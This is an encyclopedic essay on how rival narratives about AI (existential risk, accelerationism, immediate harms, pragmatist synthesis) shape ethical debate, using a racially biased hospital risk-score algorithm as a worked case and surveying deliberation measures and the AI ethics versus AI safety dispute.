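# Competing narratives about AI and their effect on ethical debate

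## What an AI narrative is and what makes another story a counter-narrative

Narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) are the accounts people give of what the technology is, whom it helps or harms, and who should make decisions about it. Companies tell them to customers and investors, campaigners to legislators, and novelists and film-makers to the public. These accounts conflict. Some describe a machine that may one day escape human control, while others describe hiring software that is already turning qualified people away. Scholars of politics, media and ethics want to know how this competition affects ethical debate, including whether rival narratives help people reason about AI and whether any of them changes what the public believes or what governments do.

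In October 2024, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues called for research on the effects of narratives about AI in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They found that news about AI surged in 2023, according to the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the university where one of the five teaches. Much of the coverage was about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request, and 46% of the articles about generative AI were negative. A negative article doesn't necessarily tell a story, though, and using the word "narrative" for several things causes a good deal of confusion in this field.

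### Narratives, frames, arguments and imaginaries

A narrative is a selective account that links events, actors and causes into a story with a lesson about what should be done. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) breaks such stories into parts that a researcher can count. These are a setting, such as the laws and evidence that most parties take for granted; characters, typically victims, villains and heroes; a plot that connects them; and a moral, which is usually a policy. A text needs only one character and some reference to public policy to count as a narrative, so "Regulators are strangling small AI firms" would qualify. This low threshold suits a researcher sorting thousands of texts, but it also admits many sentences that few listeners would call a story.

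A frame is the emphasis a message puts on some aspects of an issue, such as benefit or danger. *Discourse, framing and narrative*, a comparison of three policy research methods, cites a widely used definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, who describes framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them stand out to suggest how to understand, judge or remedy it. A journalist can frame Arctic oil drilling as an environmental problem or an economic opportunity, and neither frame has a plot. One frame can also hold several narratives. Shanahan, Raile and colleagues (2018), in *Bounded Stories*, found this in 26 interviews with floodplain decision-makers in Montana, and they give a simpler example from the dispute over gay marriage. Someone who treats marriage as a moral question may conclude that God forbids gay marriage or that the golden rule requires allowing it. The "risk"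 frame can likewise hold several narratives about AI. A researcher who shows people a message about AI's dangers has therefore tested a frame, and the result may not hold for every story of danger.

Arguments are hard to separate from narratives. In *Narrative Policy Analysis*, Roe deliberately counts both as policy narratives, which may run from a beginning to an end, as a story does, or from premises to conclusions. But an argument's premises are explicit, so a critic can accept some and reject others. A storyteller instead leads the listener to a conclusion by choosing where to begin and whose suffering to describe, and the general lesson may not follow even if every detail is true. A far-fetched story can also illustrate a sound argument.

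A sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, is larger than any of these. Brown, Larasati and colleagues quote their definition in *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A government's AI strategy with a budget and a ministry behind it may express an imaginary, but a blog post predicting human extinction does not, because nobody desires the future it describes and no institution backs the prediction. Narratives are quicker to produce and easier to discard, and people use them to build, defend or attack an imaginary.

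### Where the idea of a counter-narrative comes from

A narrative is dominant when people with influence repeat it so widely that others must answer it. A counter-narrative is a story told to contest a dominant one, often by people whom the dominant story leaves out or misdescribes.

The idea of a counter-narrative owes much to American law schools. In 1989 the law professor Richard Delgado argued in *Storytelling for Oppositionists and Others* that "outgroups", whose perspective the mainstream has suppressed, can use stories to break up the assumptions that lawyers leave unexamined. He compares those assumptions to eyeglasses that people have worn so long they no longer notice them. He supports his argument by telling the story of one event, a law school's rejection of a Black candidate named John Henry, in five ways.

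In what Delgado calls the stock story, a white professor explains to a student why the faculty voted against hiring Henry. He says that they discussed Henry for over two hours, that the pool of candidates is small, that the school mainly needs people in commercial law, and that Henry has never published in a legal journal. Henry tells a younger colleague over lunch that the faculty looked bored, asked about his grades from fifteen years ago, and wanted a Black colleague "who won't challenge them in any way". Later versions include a satire and an anonymous leaflet. The professor and Henry agree that Henry interviewed and was rejected, but Henry questions the value of the hiring criteria, while the professor focuses on procedure and never asks who chose them.

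Henry implies that many of the faculty asked about his grades, but Delgado points out that only two did, so he does not present Henry as a neutral witness. This correction is hard to reconcile with Delgado's claim that events have no single true description, because a count can correct a story only if some descriptions are wrong. It is also the most useful point in the essay for judging stories about AI, because outsiders notice what insiders miss but also exaggerate.

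Emery Roe came to counter-stories as a practising policy analyst. In his account, officials rely on policy narratives because these let them act when an issue is complex and uncertain. Roe's method begins with the dominant stories in a controversy, then collects the counterstories and the "nonstories", criticisms that offer no alternative sequence of events. The analyst compares them to try to construct a metanarrative, an account that makes sense of the disagreement and gives officials something to act on. Roe applied this method to California's dispute over the Mediterranean fruit fly between 1980 and 1982, among other cases. The handbook chapter *Narrative Policy Analysis* reserves the method for narratives whose "truth-value cannot be determined or is disputed". Predictions about superhuman AI fit that description, but a claim that a particular program discriminates usually does not,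 because someone can measure whether it does.

The philosopher Hilde Lindemann gave the idea its most demanding form in *Damaged Identities, Narrative Repair*, published in 2001 under the name Hilde Lindemann Nelson. She argues that shared stories can mark a group as morally inferior, and that this deprives its members of social goods, self-respect or both. A main example, according to Perring's review, *Damaged Identities*, is a group of hospital nurses whose experience counted for little in decisions about care. The nurses gained some recognition by meeting and comparing their experiences.

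Lindemann (2020), in *Counter the Counterstory*, restates the idea with a test of success that she calls uptake. In her account, a counterstory succeeds only when enough members of the dominant group believe it and change how they treat the people it describes. Polite attention is not enough, and she describes how listeners absorb a counterstory but carry on as before by softening its language, playing devil's advocate, or changing the subject. Even her hopeful example, the #MeToo movement against sexual violence, had won only a partial victory by this standard. Brett Kavanaugh joined the US Supreme Court despite Christine Blasey Ford's accusation of attempted rape, but Lindemann observes that almost nobody attacked Blasey Ford's character.

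Part of Lindemann's account does not carry over to AI. She says a counterstory is meant to be more accurate than the story it replaces, and that the oppressive stories it attacks are "always false". But a dominant story about AI may be partly right, and the people contesting it may be wrong. Writers also disagree about which story is dominant. In 2023 Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, wrote as though fear were the prevailing story and they were correcting it. Stanley, in *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, treats doom and boom as the prevailing stories and says both leave out energy use, badly paid labour and the collective nature of data. All three writers are contesting what they see as a dominant narrative, which is not in itself a reason to believe any of them.

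In psychology, *Personal, Master, and Alternative Narratives* (2015) lists invisibility, ubiquity and utility among the marks of a master narrative. The most prominent stories about AI are not invisible, because their opponents name them constantly. The belief that the technology will advance along its present path whatever anyone decides is a better candidate for an invisible narrative, and people who tell hopeful stories about AI and people who tell fearful ones can both hold it.

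### Four stories about generative AI

Gilardi and his colleagues sorted the public discussion into four narratives. In the existential-risk narrative, advanced AI could escape human control and cause catastrophe, even extinction. Some AI researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies tell this narrative, and Stanley notes that the people behind the technology have promoted fear and hope at once. The proposed remedy is control over the most capable systems, and Stanley reports that the most extreme version includes airstrikes on data centres.

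In the accelerationist narrative, delay is the greater danger because AI could solve global problems and its risks are minimal. This view is common among technologists and investors. Grady and Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, take a related but more cautious position and do not call for maximum speed. They see a familiar "tech panic" and want policymakers to "hit pause" on new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic passes.

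Proponents of the immediate-harms narrative point to harms AI is causing now, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access. They prioritize rules for systems already in use over preventing a distant catastrophe, which they regard as speculation. Many are academics, and Stanley adds that the researchers documenting present harms are often former employees of AI companies.

According to the balancing narrative, governments should handle present harms and future dangers within one system of governance. This view appeals to policy scholars, and Watson, Mökander and Floridi have proposed their own synthesis. Although it sounds reasonable, it is still a narrative, with the sensible coordinator as its hero. Its weakness is that it doesn't set priorities, so a regulator with few staff can't use it to decide what to do first.

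In the Hertie School summary, Gilardi's group warns that commercial, political, social or normative interests may lie behind any of the four narratives. Such interests are a reason to check a teller's claims carefully, but don't prove the claims wrong. A more serious limit is that the scheme sorts stories mainly by the size and timing of the danger, so it has no obvious place for a story about who owns the data, such as the one Stanley would like to hear. Interviews with experts have found other omissions. The scheme does give researchers distinct messages to test on people and compare, as Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later did in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

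### One algorithm, told four ways

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) helps illustrate the differences. It examines a commercial program that gives patients risk scores, which American health systems use to pick patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital studied, the program automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

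The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The disparity arose because the developers chose to predict the future cost of care as a stand-in for need. Access to care is unequal, so less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

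One version of the story treats the bias as a fixable bug. It starts with a developer choosing the wrong data to predict, and the remedy is to predict something better. The auditor is the hero, and there is no villain. The evidence for this remedy is good. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predictions of cost alone cut the bias by 84%. Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, told Inverse that whether algorithms do terrible or wonderful things is "basically up to us". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 retelling, keeps the same structure but suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may each have lacked some piece of knowledge, so its remedy is education. Both versions treat the reason hospitals spent less on Black patients as background.

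Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, makes that background central in *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*. She imagines Henrietta Lacks, a Black cancer patient of the 1950s whose cells researchers used without her consent, arriving at a hospital that has the new software. The program underestimates her needs, the hospital discharges her, and she deteriorates. Benjamin blames a health system that treats Black patients worse with or without computers. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* also places the program in a long history of mistreatment, while *Introducing the Team Card* traces the fault to an institution's choice between using the tool to cut costs and using it to widen access.

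CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers* reports a later talk in which Benjamin granted that technologies can improve but denied that this is the ultimate solution to structural racism. The 84% figure counts against the stronger view that technical repair is pointless. The best reply from people who hold that view is that a better target changes who gets into the programme but doesn't address why those people were sicker.

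An accelerationist could build a third version from the study's introduction. Such care programmes have a good reputation for improving outcomes and reducing costs, but places are scarce, and somebody has to choose among thousands of patients. Software made that choice feasible, an audit caught an error, and engineers now know how to correct it. In this version, the culprit is the alarmist who would hold up the next tool with paperwork, and the remedy is to keep deploying and fix errors as they appear. It leaves out that the patients the software passed over bore the harm and had no say in the trade. It also leaves out that the good reputation belongs to the care programmes, whatever software selects the patients.

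Someone worried about losing control of AI would start by noting that the program did what its makers asked. They asked it to predict costs when they wanted to know about need, and outsiders could rarely inspect it because companies keep such software secret. To this person, the hospital case is an early example of what could happen if a far more capable system were given a target that was slightly wrong in the same way. They would blame builders who hand decisions to systems without checking their targets, and would call for research on specifying aims, with limits on deployment in the meantime. The analogy is imperfect because this program had no aims of its own and did not resist correction. This account also reduces the Black patients to an example of a problem other than their own.

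Shanahan and colleagues use the political scientist Deborah Stone's categories for assigning responsibility for a problem: intentional, inadvertent, accidental and mechanical. Someone who calls the case a bug treats the harm as inadvertent, and the accelerationist treats it as close to accidental. In Benjamin's version, neither excuse holds, because harm that recurs for generations is foreseeable.

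All four tellers can accept every figure in the study, so testing their stories requires other evidence. If the bug version is right, the disparity should not return after developers change the target. If the structural version is right, it should reappear in other tools and at other stages of care. The accelerationist version holds only if patients as a whole did better than under the old ways of choosing patients. The loss-of-control version depends on mistakes of this kind getting harder to correct as systems become more capable, which a study of one hospital program cannot settle.

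Retelling also distorts the facts. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that tools of this kind are applied to 200 million people a year. *Introducing the Team Card* gives that figure as the number of people whose programme enrolment shows racial disparities. *AI health literacy* understates the scope of the problem, saying the researchers cautioned that their findings may not apply elsewhere, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the algorithm "is not unique" and call it typical of the industry.

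### From telling to institutional change

For one of these versions to change how hospitals choose patients, somebody would first have to tell it, and journalists, colleagues or strangers online would have to pass it on. Some of the people it reached would have to believe it, and a few of those would have to act, by voting, complaining to a regulator or drafting a bill. Finally, an institution would have to change a rule, a budget or a contract. The process can stop at any step, since millions may hear a story and not care, or believe it and do nothing. Institutions also influence the stories, because they help decide who gets a platform.

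Crow and Jones, who study policy narratives, describe political actors using stories to reach their goals, which shows that the actors expect stories to work. Testing whether they do requires different methods at different stages. Researchers using the Narrative Policy Framework study individuals through experiments, surveys and interviews, groups through the analysis of texts and networks, and institutions through archives and the step-by-step reconstruction of decisions. A researcher who counts articles can see that a story is told and circulates, but not whether people believe it. In a survey experiment, where respondents randomly receive different messages, the researcher can isolate a change of belief, but only by putting the message in front of them. A historian can follow a law or a contract to its end, but then has to separate the story's influence from that of lawsuits, lobbying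 and elections. For the hospital algorithm, telling and circulation are easy to document, from two pieces in one issue of *Science* to retellings seven years later, but counting those retellings would not show whether any hospital had replaced its software.

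## Arguments for and against letting stories compete

The four accounts of the hospital algorithm use the same figures but disagree about nearly everything else. Patients might benefit from this disagreement, because each account includes something the others leave out. They might also lose if the public remembers only the shortest one. Both can happen at once, because competition between stories can improve debate in one way and worsen it in another.

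### What a better debate would be

A debate becomes more accurate when its participants come to hold more true beliefs. It becomes more inclusive when the people affected by a technology can speak and others listen. Reasoning improves when speakers justify what they want and answer objections. Institutions become more responsive when a good argument can change a rule, a budget or a contract.

A debate can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Benjamin's story of Henrietta Lacks puts a patient at the centre of the discussion but adds no new measurement. A closed panel of statisticians could reason well without consulting any patients. A hospital might drop its software because of a scandal that newspapers had misreported, which would be responsive but not accurate. Anyone who says that competition helps debate therefore has to say which criterion they mean.

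Political scientists have done the most to measure the quality of reasons. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, based on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept its consequences, and that people find such norms by giving and criticizing reasons. Coders divide a debate into speeches and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what somebody should or should not decide.

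| What coders score | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeal to a group's interests | 2: appeal to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
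| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: speaker ignores them | 3: speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: speaker holds their position | 2: speaker offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

Someone who only says "ban hiring software" would score 0 for level of justification. Adding "because it is biased" would raise the score to 1, since this gives a reason but doesn't connect it to the ban. The speaker would score 2 by explaining that the software learned from past hires, who were mostly men, and so will reject capable women whom a ban would protect.

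Two of the index's creators tried it on a House of Commons debate about women's issues from February 1998. They rated 56 speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments (91.5%), but on only 73% of those about the level of justification. Every speaker scored 0 for constructive politics because nobody offered a compromise.

The index covers only part of what people want from a debate. Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity because coders can't observe it, and they acknowledge that the index doesn't capture barriers that keep citizens from taking part. Coders judge whether a justification is complete, not whether its facts are right, so a speaker could get the top score for two complete arguments based on false figures. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that there is no agreed score at which a debate becomes good. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, add that there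 is no standard way to combine the seven scores into one. They used language models to score 100 transcripts from the Israeli parliament, which makes large studies cheaper but doesn't fix the omissions.

For judging rival stories, the index's most serious gap is that people can score well while ignoring each other. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated debates with simulated monologues on parts of the index. The monologues averaged 2.15 out of 3 for justification and the debates 1.95. The difference means little, because the speakers were simulated and the two AI judges agreed only weakly about justification. But a measure of debate should have scored the monologues clearly lower.

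Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank the possible policies, both before and after they talk. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then takes the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. If two people's ratings correlate at −0.5 and their rankings at −0.4, they disagree about nearly everything, but the gap is only 0.1, so the pair scores 0.8. Deliberation researchers would say the two have a meta-consensus, a shared understanding of why they disagree. An accelerationist and a campaigner against human extinction could reach one by agreeing that a pause would be right if control were likely to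 fail, and then arguing about how likely that is.

### Why rivalry might help

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for open disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). He observes that everybody admits to being fallible but few people take precautions against it, especially when everyone around them shares their opinion. Hearing opponents is one such precaution. A suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true, and disputing even a false one reminds its critics why it is false. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," Mill writes, because someone who has never heard the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion.

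This argument is mainly about accuracy and the quality of reasons. It depends on people hearing the other side, ideally from someone who believes it, and being willing to weigh it. Debates about AI often fail to meet these conditions. Survey experiments can test what people do after hearing two frames. Mill concedes in the same chapter that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and he expects the benefit to go to calmer bystanders.

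Mill assumes that people with something to say can put it into words. The philosopher Miranda Fricker disputes this in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When Wood claimed unemployment benefit, she struggled to explain why she had quit, and the authorities refused the claim. Women who met to discuss such experiences then settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls Wood's earlier difficulty a hermeneutical injustice, in which a person suffers unfairly because their society lacks the concepts they need to understand their own experience or explain it to others.

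Before "algorithmic bias" became a familiar phrase, someone rejected by hiring software might likewise have blamed bad luck. If Fricker's argument is right, counter-narratives can help where fact-checking can't, because a complaint can't be checked until someone is able to state it. But a new concept doesn't prove that any particular complaint is right. It also doesn't help people who never learn that a program scored them, as presumably many of the hospital's patients never did. They would need to be told about the scoring before they could tell a story about it.

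The political theorist Chantal Mouffe defends conflict for a different reason. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) criticizes theorists who hope for a rational consensus. According to a summary by INVENT, a European inventory of cultural research, she argues that antagonism cannot be eliminated and that no consensus can include everyone. Democracies should therefore turn enemies into adversaries. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she explains that people fight an adversary's ideas hard but never question the adversary's right to defend them. She would not extend this to opponents who reject the basis of pluralist democracy.

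Mouffe would disagree with how the Discourse Quality Index scores those 56 speeches in the Commons. Members who hold their positions all day get 0 for constructive politics, but to Mouffe they may be doing their job as democratic politicians. On her view, a dispute over whether to slow AI down is partly about who gains and who loses, and experts who present it as a technical problem are hiding a political choice. Her view is less helpful on accuracy, because adversaries can respect each other's rights and still both be wrong about what a machine can do.

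### Why it might hurt

People competing for attention have a reason to simplify. In *AI and the power of narratives*, Yasmin Ibison of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, complains about media stories in which AI will either save the world or end it. She says these stories leave most people uninformed, afraid and powerless. This is a plausible judgment from someone who works on the subject, but she gives no audience data to support it.

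In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) find that some commentators who disagree about AI's future share assumptions about it. They read 31 texts by prominent commentators, including 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists" and 5 by critics of both. For example, a group of leading computer scientists warning about AI and an optimistic Bill Gates both compare human and machine intelligence as if they lay on one scale. They also found that the discourses describe AI as an agent, which hides the people who build it, and treat time in a way that leaves less room for democratic decisions. If they are right, public disagreement can keep a shared assumption from being questioned, because people who hear two opposed stories may think they have heard every side. Mill's remedy doesn't work on a belief that neither side contests. The researchers studied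 only texts, though, so they can't say whether any reader became less willing to take part in politics.

Competing stories can also divide people into camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, draw on conflict research about sorting, in which opinions that used to vary independently form two bundles. As sorting increases, fewer people share some views with both camps, and those are the people who can explain one camp to the other. Members of a camp can then reject a claim because of who makes it, which damages both accuracy and the quality of reasons.

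Money also distorts the contest, because a story can win by being heard more often, regardless of the evidence for it. Tania Duarte and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, two contributors to the series that Ibison introduces, argue that when governments and charities don't teach people about AI, technology companies do, and present it in an entirely positive light. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of extinction benefits companies too. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and may encourage rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

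Most of these objections are to the conditions under which the stories compete. Silencing one story would not make the others more careful, and somebody would have to choose which one to silence. The objections do support changing who gets heard. Ibison describes one attempt, the People's Panel on AI, whose members attended public events, questioned experts, tried AI tools and then wrote joint recommendations. Such a panel gives people time to hear several stories and ask about each, which headlines do not. It can improve inclusion and the quality of its members' reasons, but it improves responsiveness only if someone with power acts on the recommendations.

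### Dogmatists, skeptics and the four premises

In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) would rather replace the contest with a synthesis. They reduce the debate to two opposed narratives. Sociotechnical dogmatism emphasizes technology's power to bring growth and social progress, and its proponents see attempts to slow technology as misguided. The paper's leading example is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who says more technology can solve any material problem. Sociotechnical skepticism emphasizes technology's capacity to cause harm and deepen injustice, and its proponents include scholars who have documented how automated systems treat poor and Black Americans. Watson et al. call both narratives ideal types, or deliberately exaggerated models, and say few people fully accept either.

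They locate the disagreement with four premises from Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, who adapted three of them from the philosopher Margaret Boden and added the last:

- **Facts:** we can state the relevant facts about the present or future.
- **Values:** we have criteria for judging those facts.
- **Evaluation:** by those criteria, the good outweighs the bad.
- **Technology:** technology plays a key role in making that so.

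Dogmatists accept all four premises without compromise, and a skeptic can reject any of them. In the hospital software example, someone who says the harm to Black patients outweighs the gains rejects the evaluation premise. Someone who says the nurses did the good, whatever software chose the patients, rejects the technology premise. Both are mild skeptics in this scheme, because they still think evidence could settle the matter. Strong skeptics reject the facts and values premises, holding that all supposed facts are subjective and reflect relations of power. Watson and colleagues reply that this undermines the skeptics' own case. If there are no facts about who is ill and no standards for judging their treatment, a critic can't show that the software was unjust or that another policy would be better.

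The reply is good, but it works only against strong skeptics. Most of the critics the three philosophers discuss are describing harms they believe are real.

Watson and colleagues describe the other side less fairly, equating Danaher's "techno-optimism" with what they call dogmatism. But Danaher includes "probably" in his version of the argument, notes that pessimists can use the same template, and rejects strong optimism as indefensible. He thinks a modest form, in which the outcome depends on what people do, may be defensible. Someone can therefore accept all four premises provisionally and change their mind later, without the refusal to compromise that makes someone a dogmatist.

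Danaher and Königs disagree about what optimism means. For Danaher, an optimist must believe that good prevails over bad overall, whereas Königs argues that a techno-optimist need only believe that technology makes things better. A doctor who thinks the repaired software improves a health system that remains unjust is an optimist by Königs's definition but not necessarily by Danaher's.

### The pragmatist synthesis, applied to fairness and explanation

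Watson and colleagues call their alternative sociotechnical pragmatism, after the American philosophers who judged ideas by their practical consequences. A pragmatist asks what a particular system is for, compares it with the available alternative, and states the trade-offs openly. That alternative is often a bureaucratic rule and rarely a perfect human judge. The rule sorts people into a few crude categories and treats everyone in a category as equally needy.

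Their first application is fairness, and they begin with a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused over 26,000 families of benefit fraud, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte offered to resign in 2021. They attribute the accusations to a system called SyRI, but the accusations came from the tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, which used a different risk model. This mistake doesn't affect their general point. Computer scientists have proposed at least 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness and have proved that many popular ones are incompatible except in trivial cases.

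Suppose, for example, that 100 people from each of two groups apply for training, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfect program accepts exactly those 90 people. It satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires it to treat equally qualified people alike regardless of group. But it violates demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. To accept 45 people from each group, the program must reject at least 15 qualified people from the first and accept at least 15 unqualified people from the second, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 85% at best. This conflict results from the different numbers of qualified people in the two groups, so better engineering can't remove it.

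Both programs lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means giving up some of another. A program with 80% accuracy and unequal acceptance rates would be worse than necessary on both counts, and everyone should want to replace it. On the frontier, people have to choose between the goals, and dogmatists are wrong to expect software to make that choice unnecessary. According to Watson and colleagues, skeptics err by demanding results beyond the frontier, or by refusing to measure, which hands decisions back to the institutions that caused the injustice.

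The other application concerns explanations of complex models. A popular tool, SHAP, estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a particular result. It might show, for example, that low past spending lowered a patient's score. SHAP approximates the complicated model with a simple one, which can mislead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such an explanation has to be wrong somewhere, since a fully faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, she would use only models that people can understand directly. Watson and colleagues answer that maps also leave things out but still help travellers. A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and researchers must test whether either explanation helps.

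The comparison with maps defends explanation tools in general, but it doesn't answer Rudin's recommendation. If a hospital can get an understandable model that predicts equally well, it doesn't need an explanation tool. Her position is also a concrete technical proposal rather than skepticism about technology, so the scheme fits it poorly.

### Does the synthesis settle the argument?

The fairness results are a strong answer to dogmatists, and mild skeptics could accept most of the pragmatist programme. The pragmatist answer to critics who object to being scored at all is weaker. Watson and colleagues call opposing AI "on principle" nonsensical in pragmatist terms, yet they also say that an evaluation should reflect the values of the communities subject to a system's decisions. Some communities may value not being sorted by a machine. The pragmatist would ask them which trade-off they prefer,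 but does not say whether they may refuse the system altogether.

The synthesis is also another narrative, and its proponents call it one. Like the balancing narrative, it has a sensible hero who steers between two extremes, which are easy to argue against because hardly anyone holds them. Watson and colleagues say that pragmatism does more for fair and transparent AI than its rivals, but they support this with two worked cases that they call illustrative. Nobody has compared institutions that adopted pragmatism with institutions that did not.

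They also want both sides to begin from pragmatism, instead of reaching it through "meandering dialectical cycles" that delay the benefits. This is an argument against prolonged competition, and it is hard to reconcile with their praise for critics who expose problems and widen the range of policies people consider. Pragmatists can't weigh a harm that nobody has pointed out, and the people who look for harms are often those who distrust the technology most.

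Watson and colleagues admit that existential risk doesn't fit neatly on a single axis, because people who fear losing control of AI share some assumptions with dogmatists and some conclusions with skeptics. These people want to slow the technology down because they expect it to be enormously powerful. Danaher's premises describe them better than the axis does. They accept that there are facts and values, agree that technology will decide the outcome, and expect the outcome to be bad. However, a scholar who objects to AI's environmental harm also rejects the evaluation premise, so even the four premises group together people who may disagree about what AI can do.

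The pragmatist method is also hard to apply here. Pragmatists recommend judging systems case by case and redesigning them as evidence arrives. That suits a hospital program, which engineers can correct after an audit. An irreversible catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from evidence, so a pragmatist would have to decide in advance how much caution to require. Watson and colleagues note that audits and similar measures help with both near-term and long-term risks, but they don't say what to do when evidence would come too late.

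### Are AI ethics and AI safety really two sides?

The dispute many people would name first doesn't fit their axis either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, but some researchers objected that it emphasized speculative dangers over harms that companies were already causing. Journalists and participants came to describe two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety".

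In July 2023 the linguist Emily Bender objected to the popular description of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety in a post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism is a split in something that was once united, and the history that Bristow and colleagues give supports her objection. Ethics work grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and research on algorithmic bias, while safety research has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory and a community devoted to preventing existential catastrophe. In many cases the two groups had barely interacted.

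Bristow and colleagues cite a post by Bender as an example of critics who see nothing of value in the safety camp's concerns. They also report her view that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. That could explain why wealthy people worry about extinction, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. Safety researchers complain that their critics respond in this way, with insults and accusations about motive.

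Bristow and colleagues call the two camps a false binary. They point out that people also disagree about open-source models, concentrated corporate power and how much control anyone has over technology, and that many combine positions from both camps. Members of both tend to think companies take responsibility too lightly, and they support many of the same policies. The researchers still find real differences, perhaps the deepest of which is about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Safety research also tends to reflect concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research tends to reflect concern for those who are worst off now.

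The two labels sort people badly, but the disagreement matters for some decisions. People from either camp could vote for independent audits, but the camps would probably disagree over how to divide a research budget or whether to stop training a powerful model that had not yet harmed anyone. The number of researchers who fit each stereotype is unknown. Bristow and colleagues did not count them, and they give no figures for their belief that only a minority oppose bridging the divide.

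Their proposals for narrowing it include giving different teams in an institution responsibility for different risks, and testing disputed claims, such as the distraction hypothesis, with evidence. They also ask people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right. A safety researcher could do this by criticizing colleagues who dismiss discrimination as trivial, and an ethics researcher by acknowledging that some recent advances are real. In return for working together, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Safety researchers could admit this without giving up any belief about the danger.

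## Text studies and interviews: whose stories are heard and whose are missing

Groups other than the ethics and safety camps also tell stories about AI. Researchers study texts published by companies, officials and journalists to find out which stories circulate most, who tells them and who rarely gets to speak. Some also interview people who work on AI, because text studies miss stories that were never published.

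### From counting words to claiming dominance

Researchers begin a text study by choosing whose texts to collect, from which years, and which search terms a text must contain. They then need the texts sorted before they can interpret the counts. People can sort them by hand, as coders using the Discourse Quality Index do. In topic modelling, a program groups words that appear in similar contexts, and the researcher decides what each group is about.

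Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, applied these steps to the public language of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They collected 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 research publications that mention ethics. They counted 75 concepts year by year, treating variants such as "safe" and "safely" as one concept. A program then grouped two- and three-word phrases by meaning, and the researchers named the groups. They also read the texts that mention ethics.

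Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contain "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces a new chief compliance officer and includes the word as part of his former job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven use the word in the text. By contrast, "safe" and its variants appear 687 times in 2024 alone, and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI's research publications mention ethics more often, in 31 of 180 (17.2%), and two of the three that use the word most had co-authors from outside the company.

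Word counts can mislead unless somebody also reads the texts. "Policy" appears 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, against 16 for "safe", but most of the early mentions use it as a technical term from reinforcement learning, not to mean regulation. Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, and a policy is the rule by which the program chooses its next action. OpenAI began using the word regularly for governance only in 2023 and 2024.

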